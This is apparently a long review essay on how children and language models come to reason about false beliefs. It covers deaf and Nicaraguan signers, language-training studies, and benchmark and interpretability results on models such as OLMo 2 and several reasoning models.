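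They also suggest how a child could learn this. Most children have heard someone at home say "You said you fed the dog but you did not!" The child can remember what the person said and see the hungry dog. She can't see a thought, but "You thought you fed the dog" has the same form, so she can apply what she learned from "said".

Three-year-olds have trouble with these sentences. In one test, they hear that a woman said she found her slipper, but that it was really a mouse. Asked what the woman said she found, they answer "mouse", although they have just heard the answer. Four- and five-year-olds answer "slipper", and children begin to pass explicit false-belief tests at around the same age.

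De Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children aged three to five from under-resourced communities over several months to find out whether the two abilities are connected. At the start, false-belief reasoning was related to vocabulary, the ability to suppress an obvious answer, and comprehension of complement clauses. At the last test, comprehension of complement clauses was the main direct predictor of false-belief reasoning, while vocabulary and the ability to suppress an obvious answer contributed largely through their earlier effects.

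Cantonese is a problem for a strict version of this view. The language has almost no surface markers for complement clauses, and children in Hong Kong do badly on the comprehension test even at age six. De Villiers and de Villiers report that these children didn't seem to need to master the clauses before they could reason about false beliefs. Other researchers give more weight to mental verbs such as "know" and "think", or to conversation about what people want and believe.

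Whichever part of language matters, language and theory of mind are strongly linked in children with language impairment. Aalborg University's *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* (2016) summarises Kristine Kahr Nilsson and Kristine Jensen de López's meta-analysis of 17 studies, which covered 745 children aged 4 to 12. Children with language impairment scored 0.98 standard deviations below their peers on theory of mind tests. If scores follow a normal curve, the average child with language impairment does worse than about 84% of typically developing children.

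The link with what parents say is weaker. *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood*, a meta-analysis of 93 studies, found a modest association between parents' talk about mental states and their children's false-belief understanding, which held after controlling for the children's verbal ability. All these figures are correlations. Parents may talk more about thoughts to a child who already seems interested in them.

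### Deaf children with hearing and with signing parents

More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. These children can follow little of what their families say, either to them or to each other. Deaf children of signing parents can follow both from birth. If access to language matters for understanding beliefs, the two groups should differ in that understanding, even though both are deaf.

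*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) begins its review with a 1995 study by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal. They tested 26 Australian children with severe or profound deafness, whose average age was ten and a half. Only 35% passed both versions of the false-belief task, which most hearing children pass by about age five. Only two of the children had signing parents, and both did well.

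Peterson and Siegal followed this up by giving three tasks to 59 deaf children. The 34 late signers, who had severe or profound hearing loss and came from hearing families, passed 1.44 tasks on average. The 11 native signers, who had a deaf signer at home, passed 2.73. The other 14, who had milder hearing loss and used spoken language, passed 2.21, and hearing preschoolers passed 2.52. Teachers rated the three deaf groups as about equally good at communicating, so the late signers' current fluency doesn't obviously explain their lower scores. But the ratings were coarse, on scales of one to five.

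*Language and theory of mind* (Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister, 2007) tested a larger group of 176 deaf children, aged from almost four to eight, using either American Sign Language or spoken English. Those with hearing parents were significantly delayed in theory of mind, whichever language they used. The delay isn't necessarily permanent. *The development of theory of mind in deaf children* (Russell, Hosie and colleagues) found that significantly more deaf children passed a theory-of-mind test at 13 to 16 than at younger ages.

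Learning sign language early may not be enough either. Among 61 deaf pupils in Estonia and Sweden, native signers in bilingual schools scored 6.59 out of 8 on theory-of-mind tasks, almost the same as hearing children (6.56). Native signers in schools that taught through speech and lip-reading scored 4.46, no better than Estonian late signers. The researchers concluded that children need continuing access to sign language. However, families and schools had chosen the placements, and the two groups of native signers had only 11 and 13 pupils.

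These results support the view that language matters, but they can't separate the effects of conversation and overhearing, because a deaf child in a hearing family loses both. She also loses some of the joint activity that Tomasello's theory relies on, since it is hard to plan a game with someone who can't understand you. One small study in the review suggests that a difference between deaf and hearing children appears very early. It tracked the eye movements of ten deaf and ten hearing toddlers, averaging about 23 months old, as they watched a character who had a true or a false belief. The groups differed only when the belief was false. Children don't usually say sentences like "she thinks that..." until they are three or older, so a lack of practice with this grammar is unlikely to explain the difference.

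### Signers in Nicaragua

Nicaragua had no national sign language until the late 1970s, when deaf children came together at a new centre for special education in Managua and created one. The first cohort had no older signers to learn from, and their language had few signs for mental states. Children who entered the school later made the language richer.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. They recorded how often the signers used signs for mental states and gave them a false-belief test that required little language. Scientific American describes the test as a picture version of the usual story about a moved object. The signer chooses the last picture, which shows the returning boy looking for his toy in either the old place or the new one.

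Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children produced few signs for mental states and failed the false-belief test. Signers whose language developed during the two years also got better at false-belief reasoning. Pyers and Senghas conclude that language learning drives the change "over and above social experience", since the adults who failed had decades of social experience. But people usually learn new signs by talking more with other signers, so the improvement could have come from the signs, the conversations, or both.

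Another Nicaraguan study, by Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl, compared 11 people who learned the sign language before age ten with 11 who learned it after twelve. Meristo and Surian report that 10 of the early learners and 4 of the late learners passed a false-belief test with thought bubbles. The two groups told equally complex stories. Late learners talked about mental states but often left out deception and lack of knowledge.

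Some deaf Nicaraguans never join the signing community and instead communicate with hearing relatives through their own gestures, called homesign. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35, six first-cohort signers, and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

In one false-belief test, the participant saw plates with one, two and four biscuits, picked the plate with four, and then discovered that those biscuits were fake. A newcomer who hadn't seen any of this then arrived, and the participant could earn a small sum by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. In the other test, a matchbox contained a key, and the participant had to predict whether the newcomer would match the box with a candle or a padlock.

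| Group | Predicted the fake biscuits | Predicted the candle or cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would choose what they themselves now knew to be right. Yet they could take another person's visual perspective. All four could say what another person saw on the far side of a card, and they did about as well as the other groups at judging how an object looked from someone else's seat. Gagne and Coppola conclude that, without a shared language, a lifetime of watching other people isn't enough to learn to predict what someone with a false belief will choose.

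The sample is too small to be sure. All four homesigners failed the biscuit test, but only seven of the 18 participants passed it. If those seven had been picked at random, all four homesigners would have failed about one time in nine. Half of the Spanish speakers also failed, though they had a full language from birth. Gagne and Coppola suspect that schooling and meeting people outside the family also matter.

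Homesigners have taken part in family life, friendships and work for decades, and Gagne and Coppola describe their social lives as fairly typical. Whatever they lack hasn't stopped them from living and working with others. Because they interact with people as well as watch them, their results count against the idea that watching, or even interaction without a shared language, is enough.

### Adding sentences or conversation

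Training studies can test cause and effect more directly. In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (Lohmann and Tomasello, 2003), three-year-olds had three sessions with an adult. Some children handled deceptive objects and discussed, without any mental verbs, what the objects looked like and what they really were. Others heard complement clauses but saw no deceptive objects. Both groups improved on false-belief tests, and children who received both kinds of training improved most. Children who saw the deceptive objects with little language didn't improve.

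In *The Influence of Language on Theory of Mind*, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained children aged three to almost five on complement clauses, false-belief stories, or relative clauses. Only the children trained on complement clauses or false-belief stories improved at false-belief reasoning.

In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues found serious flaws in this work. Hale and Tager-Flusberg's complement training contained only two genuine complement clauses, because most sentences quoted speech directly ("The boy says, 'I kissed Grover'"). In Lohmann and Tomasello's study, the group that wasn't supposed to hear complement clauses seems to have heard "Let's hear what he says" 16 times. Both studies also used complement clauses in the false-belief tests, so training may simply have helped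 children understand the questions.

Thomsen and colleagues corrected this in a study of 76 English three-year-olds. All the children did the same activities in eight sessions over four weeks, including exploring deceptive objects and watching hiding games in a doll's house. Only the adult's sentences differed. One group heard "That's a tiger", another "I think that that's a tiger", and a third "He thinks that that's a tiger". The tests contained no complement clauses like those in the "I" and "he" sentences. Children who heard the "I" sentences improved significantly more than those who heard the simple sentences. Children who heard the "he" sentences didn't, but their improvement didn't differ significantly from the "I" group's, so the study doesn't show that "I" sentences work better than "he" sentences. The researchers hadn't registered their plan in advance.

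An earlier study by Alice Gola (2012) found the opposite pattern. Children who heard sentences about "you" or other people improved, but those who heard "I" did not. The study had only 12 children per group, and Thomsen and colleagues point out that its tests used the same constructions as the successful training. They consider it uninformative about which grammatical person works better.

In all these studies, an adult sat with the child and talked. Valerie San Juan and Janet Astington came closer to testing mere exposure by showing videos with complement clauses to children aged two and a half to four and a half, in two sessions. The children's spoken answers on false-belief tests didn't improve, but their eye movements suggested better anticipation of where a character would look. Thomsen and colleagues think the children may have had too little chance to engage with the material. They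 also note that only the eye-movement test had prompts with complement clauses, so its result has the same weakness as the earlier ones. Two sessions is also very little training, whether or not the child has a partner.

Two other studies varied conversation itself. Pronina and colleagues (2021), in *Interactional training interventions boost*, had 83 three- and four-year-olds listen to stories rich in mental-state terms. A trainer then guided some of them to talk about the characters' minds, while the rest did other activities. The conversations had no significant effect on theory of mind but improved pragmatic skill, the ability to use language appropriately with other people. Every child heard the stories, so the study doesn't show what the children learned from them.

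In *Do Conversations and Mental States Independently Influence Theory of Mind Development*, Lecce, Bianco and Chierchia (2026) trained primary school children, varying whether the training dealt with mental states and whether it included conversation. Training about mental states improved performance on both the task the children had practised and a new one. Conversation improved performance only on the practised task. This is the best evidence here that content can matter more than taking part in conversation, at least for tests of theory of mind. But these children had already had years of conversation, so the result doesn't show that a learner could do without it from the start.

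### Infants who seem to track beliefs

Infants may understand something about false beliefs before they have much language. *False belief understanding in deaf children* describes tests of infants between 6 and 24 months that measure where and how long they look. In a typical wordless version of the false-belief task, an object is moved while a character is away. Infants look longer if the character returns and goes straight to the object's new place, as though this surprised them. If they are reasoning about the character's belief, the ability can't come from language, although language might still help children put it into words or use it deliberately.

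Many laboratories have since failed to reproduce such findings. Kaltefleiter writes in a dissertation that failed replications have begun to dominate the field, and de Villiers and de Villiers add that failures often go unpublished. Even in the successful studies, infants could have been following a simpler rule, that people go to where they last saw something. Older children's results on these looking tests also don't consistently match their results on explicit tests. The infant studies are therefore weak evidence against a role for language. The toddler study in Meristo and Surian's review calls for the same caution because it also relied on eye movements.

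### What carries over to a learner of text

Homesigners have partners, bodies and goals but no shared language, whereas a base model has a great deal of language and nothing else. Both homesigners and late signers have difficulty with false beliefs, which suggests that language contributes something that social life alone doesn't easily provide. Part of that contribution, such as the grammar of "she thinks that...", is abundant in text, so it is more plausible that a model could learn to reason about beliefs by reading.

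The studies can't show that reading is enough, because even native signers and children in the training groups played, quarrelled and wanted things while they learned from language. Thomsen and colleagues point out that a child who hears "I hope he's on his way" can often see signs of how the speaker feels. Readers rarely get comparable help from text.

These studies also provide little evidence about cooperation, because nearly all of them measured whether participants could work out what someone believes. Children seem to become cooperative partners before they can do this reliably. They cooperate with strangers at two or three but usually don't pass explicit false-belief tests until about four. A model trained on text could learn to work out what someone believes without learning to cooperate.

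Every child who overhears language also interacts with people, so no human case isolates the effect of exposure to language. Because a model trained only on recorded text gets exposure without interaction, some researchers use language models to test how much false-belief reasoning can come from exposure alone.

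## False-belief tests of models trained on text

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski proposed that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of training on text. GPT-3.5 solved 93% of his false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). For a 2024 version of the study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Tomer Ullman had already responded to Kosinski in 2023 by making small changes to stories of this kind. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label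 had fooled them. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wide range of theory-of-mind tests. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn's *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) cites that comparison as evidence that large proprietary models do about as well as adults.

Most of this argument was about closed models that had been post-trained, so neither side's results show what models can learn from text alone. Three studies from 2026 use open models, many of them base models. All three use the same 192 passages, which Sean Trott and colleagues wrote for a 2023 study.

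### One story in sixteen versions

In one of the twelve scenarios, David and Marta come home with wine for a party. David stores the wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. In the false-belief version, he goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is away. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it before he goes out. In both versions, he comes back wanting the wine, and the passage stops mid-sentence. Half of the passages end with "David thinks the wine is in the" and half with "David goes to get the wine from the".

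The garage is the start location and the fridge is the end location. A model with any fixed habit, such as always naming the garage or the place mentioned last, gets exactly half of the 192 passages right.

The 2023 study also gave the passages to 613 people, one passage each. They completed the last sentence correctly about 82.7% of the time, so the test isn't trivial even for adults.

### How much the models pick up

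Trott and colleagues first tested whether each of their 41 models was sensitive to what David knows. They counted a model as sensitive if its log odds shifted reliably towards the garage when he missed the move. Fourteen models met this criterion after a correction for the number of models tested.

This is a lower standard than answering correctly. Suppose a model makes "garage" twenty times as probable as "fridge" when David was away, and three times as probable when he watched. What David saw clearly affects the probabilities, but the model favors "garage" either way, so it gets every true-belief story wrong. The best models in the sample reached 74.5% accuracy, about eight percentage points below people. They were versions of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, including the base model. All 41 models averaged 56.4%, when guessing would give 50%.

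The figure of fourteen in 41 reflects the many small models in the sample as much as the abilities of language models in general. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, mostly with about 70 billion parameters, all seven were sensitive, but their accuracy ranged only from 57.8% to 73.4%.

Trott and colleagues then tested whether any model could fully account for the effect of David's knowledge on people's answers. If people answered purely from the patterns of language that a model learns, then adding a variable for whether David saw the move wouldn't improve predictions of their answers based on the model's log odds for each passage. Adding it improved the predictions for every model. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages.

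They conclude that the statistics of language can produce some sensitivity to belief but don't account for the human level of it. They mention grounding in the physical world, social interaction and innate biology as possible sources of the rest. The result doesn't distinguish between these, and it doesn't rule out text as a source, since a larger or better-trained base model might close the gap. The sample also leaves out the strongest closed models. But the tested models have read orders of magnitude more language than any person hears in a lifetime, so people evidently get their sensitivity to belief from far less language, or from something else.

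### Why a high false-belief score misleads

To measure how far a model's answers depend on what David saw, one can compare how often it names the start location in the two versions:

$$S = P(\text{start} \mid \text{false belief}) - P(\text{start} \mid \text{true belief})$$

The sensitivity $S$ is 1 for a model that always answers correctly and 0 for a model that ignores what David saw, however often it says "garage". In a true-belief story, naming the start location is the mistake, so the second term is 1 minus the true-belief accuracy and can be calculated from published scores.

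Kouwenhoven and colleagues report the accuracy of four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. With the "thinks" ending, the 13B model gets 0.938 of the false-belief stories right, which is better than people do. But it gets only 0.188 of the true-belief stories right, so its sensitivity is

$$S = 0.938 - (1 - 0.188) = 0.126$$

The 32B model has a lower false-belief score of 0.833 when the story ends with David going to get the wine. Its true-belief score is 0.750, and so

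$$S = 0.833 - (1 - 0.750) = 0.583$$

Judged by false-belief stories alone, the 13B model would seem to be better at tracking what David knows. In fact it names the garage nearly every time, whether he saw the move or not. The same calculation for all four sizes gives:

| Model | Ending | "Start" under false belief | "Start" under true belief | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | goes to get | 0.250 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
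| 1B | thinks | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.042 |
| 7B | goes to get | 0.042 | 0.000 | 0.042 |
| 7B | thinks | 0.562 | 0.312 | 0.250 |
| 13B | goes to get | 0.542 | 0.104 | 0.438 |
| 13B | thinks | 0.938 | 0.812 | 0.126 |
| 32B | goes to get | 0.833 | 0.250 | 0.583 |
| 32B | thinks | 0.979 | 0.646 | 0.333 |

When the story ends with David going to get the wine, the 7B model does the opposite and almost always names the place where the wine really is. It therefore gets every true-belief story right but only two of the 48 false-belief stories.

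Sensitivity also equals twice the average accuracy minus 1, so the human accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.65. The 32B base model reaches 0.46 when both endings count equally. This is substantial perspective-taking for a model that has never interacted with a partner, although each figure in the table comes from only 48 passages built on the same twelve scenarios.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues' four scores for the 13B model average 64%, about ten points lower than Trott and colleagues report for the same model. This may be because Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the model as it was at the end of its main pretraining stage, or because they used a slightly different formula for the probability of a whole word. The gap is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points between models.

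### What the word "thinks" does

The "thinks" ending makes all four sizes of OLMo 2 name the garage more often in both versions of the story. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same pattern in all 17 of their models, with the word raising accuracy on false-belief stories and lowering it on true-belief stories. They write in one sentence that spelling out the character's mental state hurts false-belief reasoning, but their figures show the reverse at every size, as does the rest of the paper.

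Models probably learn this habit from people. People usually say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" when they know that Bo went, and "Alex thinks" when they doubt it or know it is false. A model that has read many such sentences can learn that what follows "thinks" is often false. The bias in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range that Trott and colleagues found in models. So text seems to be enough to learn how people use the word, but no model in that study matched people in using what David saw. Trott and colleagues suggest that a learner can pick up the use of "thinks" as a fact about the word, but that using what David saw requires it to build a picture of the situation and track who knows what.

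Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed a model's internal state to test whether the word "thinks" causes its answers. They ran a post-trained version of OLMo 2 7B on pairs of passages that differed only in the ending. They took the model's state at the last word of the "thinks" ending and subtracted its state at the last word of the "goes to get" ending. They then added the result, which they call a think vector, to the model's state, or subtracted it, while the model processed other passages. For each scenario, they computed the vector from the other eleven, so it couldn't contain anything about the story being tested.

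When David was away during the move and then went to get the wine, adding the vector raised accuracy and subtracting it lowered accuracy. When he had watched the move, the effects reversed. Subtracting the vector also improved answers to true-belief stories with "thinks", where the model had been doing badly. But adding it to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think this may have disrupted answers that were already about as good as they could be.

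This is good evidence that the wording of the ending affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the verb is responsible, because "thinks the wine is in the" and "goes to get the wine from the" also differ in their prepositions and in whether they describe an action. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that they tried only two verbs and suggest testing others next, such as "believe" and "assume".

### Late and patchy learning

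The studies of finished models don't show how this ability develops. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Pamela Rivière, Cameron Jones and Sean Trott tested seven base models at many points during pretraining. Four came from Pythia, an older family trained on about 300 billion tokens. The other three were different sizes of OLMo 2, trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens.

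Neither a large model nor a large amount of training text was enough on its own. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance throughout pretraining, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 improved, and only towards the end of pretraining. This may explain why Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of the amount of text in their 41 models, since more text helps only models that are large enough.

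Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that OLMo 2 passed 80% on a standard grammar test long before it did better than chance on false-belief stories. The false-belief result took at least ten times as much training text, but the exact ratio is uncertain. They describe it as about 25, but the percentages of training tokens they report (0.05% and 12.5%) give 250, and the token counts in their appendix (25 billion and 300 billion) give 12. The model's grammar scores then stayed stable, while its false-belief scores kept going up and down.

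The 13B model's late improvement came partly from naming the garage more often. Near the end of pretraining, its accuracy suddenly rose on false-belief stories without "thinks" and, at the same time, suddenly fell on true-belief stories with "thinks". Naming the garage more often would be enough to produce both changes. The model did learn something besides this, because its final sensitivity without "thinks" is 0.438, but a curve showing only the false-belief stories would make its progress look much greater than it was.

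Rivière and colleagues also asked about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so knows in every version that it is in the fridge. When the last sentence read "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13B model favoured the garage. This preference was stronger when David had missed the move, although what David saw does not affect what Marta knows. The model seems to have detected that someone in the story was mistaken without firmly linking the mistake to David.

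The model answered only some questions about plain facts correctly. It learned to identify where the wine was at the start and at the end before it could handle false beliefs. It also correctly named Marta as the person who moved the wine to the fridge, but it wrongly favoured Marta again when asked who had put the wine in the garage. Simpler wording of the questions didn't help. Its correct answer about the fridge is therefore poor evidence that it kept track of the two people, because always answering "Marta" would also get that question right.

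The model is better at predicting David's mistake than at stating that he put the wine in the garage. This is strange, because he is mistaken only because he put it there and didn't see it being removed. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of one ability to reason about minds. A delivery robot with the same limitation could correctly predict that Mara will go to the north gate, then expect the same mistake from the market manager who moved the handovers.

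### Belief and reality inside the model

A model's answers can be poor even if it represents a character's belief well internally. Van Duijn and colleagues describe 2024 work by Zhu and colleagues on two models with about 7 billion parameters. While the models processed false-belief stories, simple classifiers could separately read from their internal states what the protagonist believed and what was true. These representations became more reliable with model size and with instruction tuning.

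In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) intervened in the models instead of relying on a classifier, which can find information that the model never uses. They used very short texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the facts.

In one experiment, Steele and colleagues give a model a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue. When the model is about to answer "blue", they replace only a small part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on a similar text in which the colour is red. The answer changes to "red". Copying a random part of the same size has no effect, so they call the part that changes the answer a slot for the colour.

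Swapping the slot changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about belief, so the slot doesn't record whether the colour is something Anna believes or something true. A different part of the state, at the point where the question is asked, selects which of the two colours the model gives. Swapping this second part can turn an answer about Anna's belief into an answer about reality without bringing in any colour from the other text. The same arrangement appeared in models from three families, including OLMo 2 7B, and the main results come from base models. So training on text alone can produce an internal mechanism that separates a person's belief from the facts, and the model's answers depend on it.

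OLMo 2 7B nevertheless did very badly on the stories about David. The short texts are an easier test. In the version closest to a false-belief story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this, and three with 7 billion passed regardless of which painter came first. But the text states whom Carol saw, so the model only has to find the colour that goes with that person. In the story about David, it has to work out from his trip to buy snacks that he saw nothing. The questions about the short texts are also always about what someone thinks. Steele and colleagues say that these texts don't test predictions of what people will do, which is what the model has to make to complete "David goes to get the wine from the".

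A base model of this size probably has less trouble storing two versions of the facts than working out from events who knows which version, or than using that information when the text doesn't mention beliefs.

### What post-training changed

There is reason to expect post-training to help, though the evidence so far is mixed. Human conversation rewards people for taking their listener's perspective. In 2023, Max van Duijn and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning exerts a similar pressure, because it rewards helpful answers and penalises failures to understand what the user wants.

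Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of instruction tuning on accuracy. The test uses unfinished sentences, which might be unfair to models tuned to answer questions, so they also presented the same passages as questions in each model's own chat format. The average accuracy of the 21 tuned models rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues did find gains over base models from both instruction tuning and further training in reasoning, but the gains were uneven. Instruction tuning helped most where base models are weakest, on false-belief stories without the word "thinks". Reasoning training lowered accuracy on those same stories and on true-belief stories, so these models depended even more on the wording. In OLMo 2, the smaller models improved on false-belief stories after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation,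 while the 32B model became clearly worse on true-belief stories.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies analysed their data differently. Trott and colleagues used one average accuracy per model, in which a gain on one kind of story can cancel out a loss on another. Kouwenhoven and colleagues analysed individual answers and kept the kinds of story apart. The two studies also tested partly different models. Rivière and colleagues provide some support for Kouwenhoven and colleagues' approach. They found that during post-training, OLMo 2 13B improved markedly on false-belief stories without "thinks", but its bias on true-belief stories with "thinks" remained.

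None of this shows that practice with a partner helps, because much of this post-training isn't interactive. A model can improve by seeing more examples of good answers, or by getting better at using what it already represented. If van Duijn's hypothesis is right, post-training pushes the model to cooperate mainly through people's judgements of finished answers.

### Reasoning models

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found poor results for reasoning training, but they measured the probability of the next word, so a reasoning model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) let such models reason before answering. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model, all since superseded, and ran Claude both with and without its reasoning.

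Every model answered all the standard false-belief stories correctly. On the harder stories, about what one character believes another believes, only Grok-3-mini fell short of a perfect score, with 0.67. Each level had only three stories, and the models sometimes wrote that they had recognised a famous test, so de Haan and colleagues also wrote fourteen new questions based on Ullman's alterations. They didn't reuse his own because those may have been in newer models' training data.

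In one of these, Jake puts children's toys in a shoebox, closes it, writes "nike shoes" on it himself and then reads the label. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes because the label overrides his memory. When asked why, it corrected itself. Claude scored 10 out of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without, and the other reasoning models scored between 9 and 9.5. De Haan and colleagues think the models could already solve such problems and that reasoning makes them more robust to unusual wording. They point out that Claude without reasoning isn't a base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

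Almost every model failed the same four of the fourteen questions. In these, the container is transparent, or the object is on something instead of in it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is away. The flower is in plain view when Adu returns, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues argue that such changes seem trivial only to someone who can picture the room. That may partly explain the error, but Claude also named the type of test and then gave the answer that type usually requires, which is the weakness Ullman had pointed out in GPT-3.5.

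De Haan and colleagues also reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, and some of them show the same trap as the OLMo 2 figures. On a reworded set of false-belief and true-belief stories, OpenAI's o3-mini had these scores at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
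| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

More reasoning brought the model close to perfect on false-belief stories but didn't change its average accuracy, because the model became more likely to say that people were mistaken whether or not they were. This didn't happen with o1, an earlier OpenAI model. With more reasoning, its true-belief accuracy rose from 37% to 49%, while its false-belief accuracy stayed above 95%.

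The same data contain better evidence for robustness. FANToM tests models on conversations in which some participants miss part of what the others say. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. The reasoning model o1-preview got credit for 44.4% of conversations, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, for 11.1%. But o3-mini, which also reasons first, never got above 2%, so reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness.

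### Have the models seen the test before?

False-belief stories appear in textbooks, papers and websites, so a model could pass a test by remembering the stories. For most models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data included them. But OLMo 2's developers have published its training data, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched it for the 192 passages.

The researchers searched the post-training data, about 437,000 samples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for its successor, OLMo 3, and found no exact matches for the test passages. They did not search the pretraining text this way, but they ruled out some sources, such as code, Wikipedia and academic papers, as unlikely to contain the passages. They found seven entries for pages that link to the test data in the index of Common Crawl, the large web archive that supplies much of the text, but the crawler had saved those pages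 without the passages. Most of one other collection was older than the test.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues write that they are certain the passages aren't in the training data. Their search makes it very unlikely that the model saw the whole set, but it doesn't justify certainty. They ruled out some sources by type without searching them, and papers about the test often print a sample passage or two.

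The results are stronger evidence against memorised answers. A model that had memorised the answers would do well on both versions, but OLMo 2 13B gets most true-belief stories with "thinks" wrong.

A more serious possibility is that the models have learned how such stories usually go. In most published stories in which someone moves an object, the owner is mistaken about where it is, and a search for exact wording can't detect whether a model has learned that pattern. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think that the largest OLMo 2 model may have learned it, which would explain why it answers "garage" so often even when David knows the object isn't there. The pattern can explain a high false-belief score, but it explains sensitivity less easily. The two versions of David's story have the same people, places and events, so a model that followed only the pattern would give the same answer to both.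 The 32B base model, with a sensitivity of 0.583, usually gives different answers.

The model could still have learned the contrast from published experiments, many of which include true-belief stories as controls. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose testing this directly by pretraining a model on text with no stories in the standard format. If that model were still sensitive to what David saw, it would have had to learn this from ordinary writing about people who missed something.

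## Whether models act on what a partner knows

In a false-belief test, the model only has to say where David will look. A model with a partner also has to use such an answer, for example to choose a message or an action that will work given what the partner knows. Researchers who test this step keep finding models that act as if the partner shared their knowledge.

### Predicting what an uninformed person will do

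Models make this mistake even when they only answer questions about stories. *SimpleToM*, the test with the mouldy crisps, has 1,147 stories, each checked by three people. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Gu and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 98.5% on whether the person was aware of the problem, 64.4% on what the person would do next, and 40.0% on whether that was reasonable. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, scored 97.8%, 58.2% and 10.0% on the same questions.

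A score of 10% is far worse than guessing, so uncertainty can't explain it. The model regularly judges people like Mary unreasonable for buying crisps that only the reader knows to be mouldy. Reasoning step by step helps only partly. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. Even after writing out its reasoning, GPT-4o concluded that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, although the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

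Gu and colleagues then put the model's own answer about awareness into the prompt before asking about behaviour. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o improved too, but still judged only 42.2% of the actions correctly. The models had often made the inference they needed but didn't use it without help. However, the reminder is also a hint that awareness matters. Working that out is part of the task, and a delivery robot would have to do it without a reminder.

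*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same pattern in small open models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour, and a reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for a model of the same name, so the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. It also depends on the stories, since no model's gap was larger than 8.5 percentage points on OpenToM, another collection.

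### Choosing the same word without talking

In these tests the model only reads, but *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) makes it a player in a two-player game. Both players see the same four words, each in their own random order, and they win if they choose the same word. They can't communicate, so they need a Schelling point, an option that each chooses because each expects the other to choose it. Each player has a profession, and the researchers vary which players know their partner's.

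A tailor and a surgeon have to choose the same word from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If each knows the other's profession, and both know that they do, the right word is "stitches", because it is the only one connected with both jobs. "Fabric" would suit the tailor and "scalpel" the surgeon, but neither can tell who should give way.

Now suppose that the tailor knows she is playing with a surgeon, while the surgeon knows only that the other player knows his profession. The right word becomes "scalpel". The surgeon can't look for a word that links their professions because he doesn't know hers, so his natural choice is the word most typical of his own. The tailor has to see this and give up both "fabric" and "stitches", even though "stitches" links the two professions.

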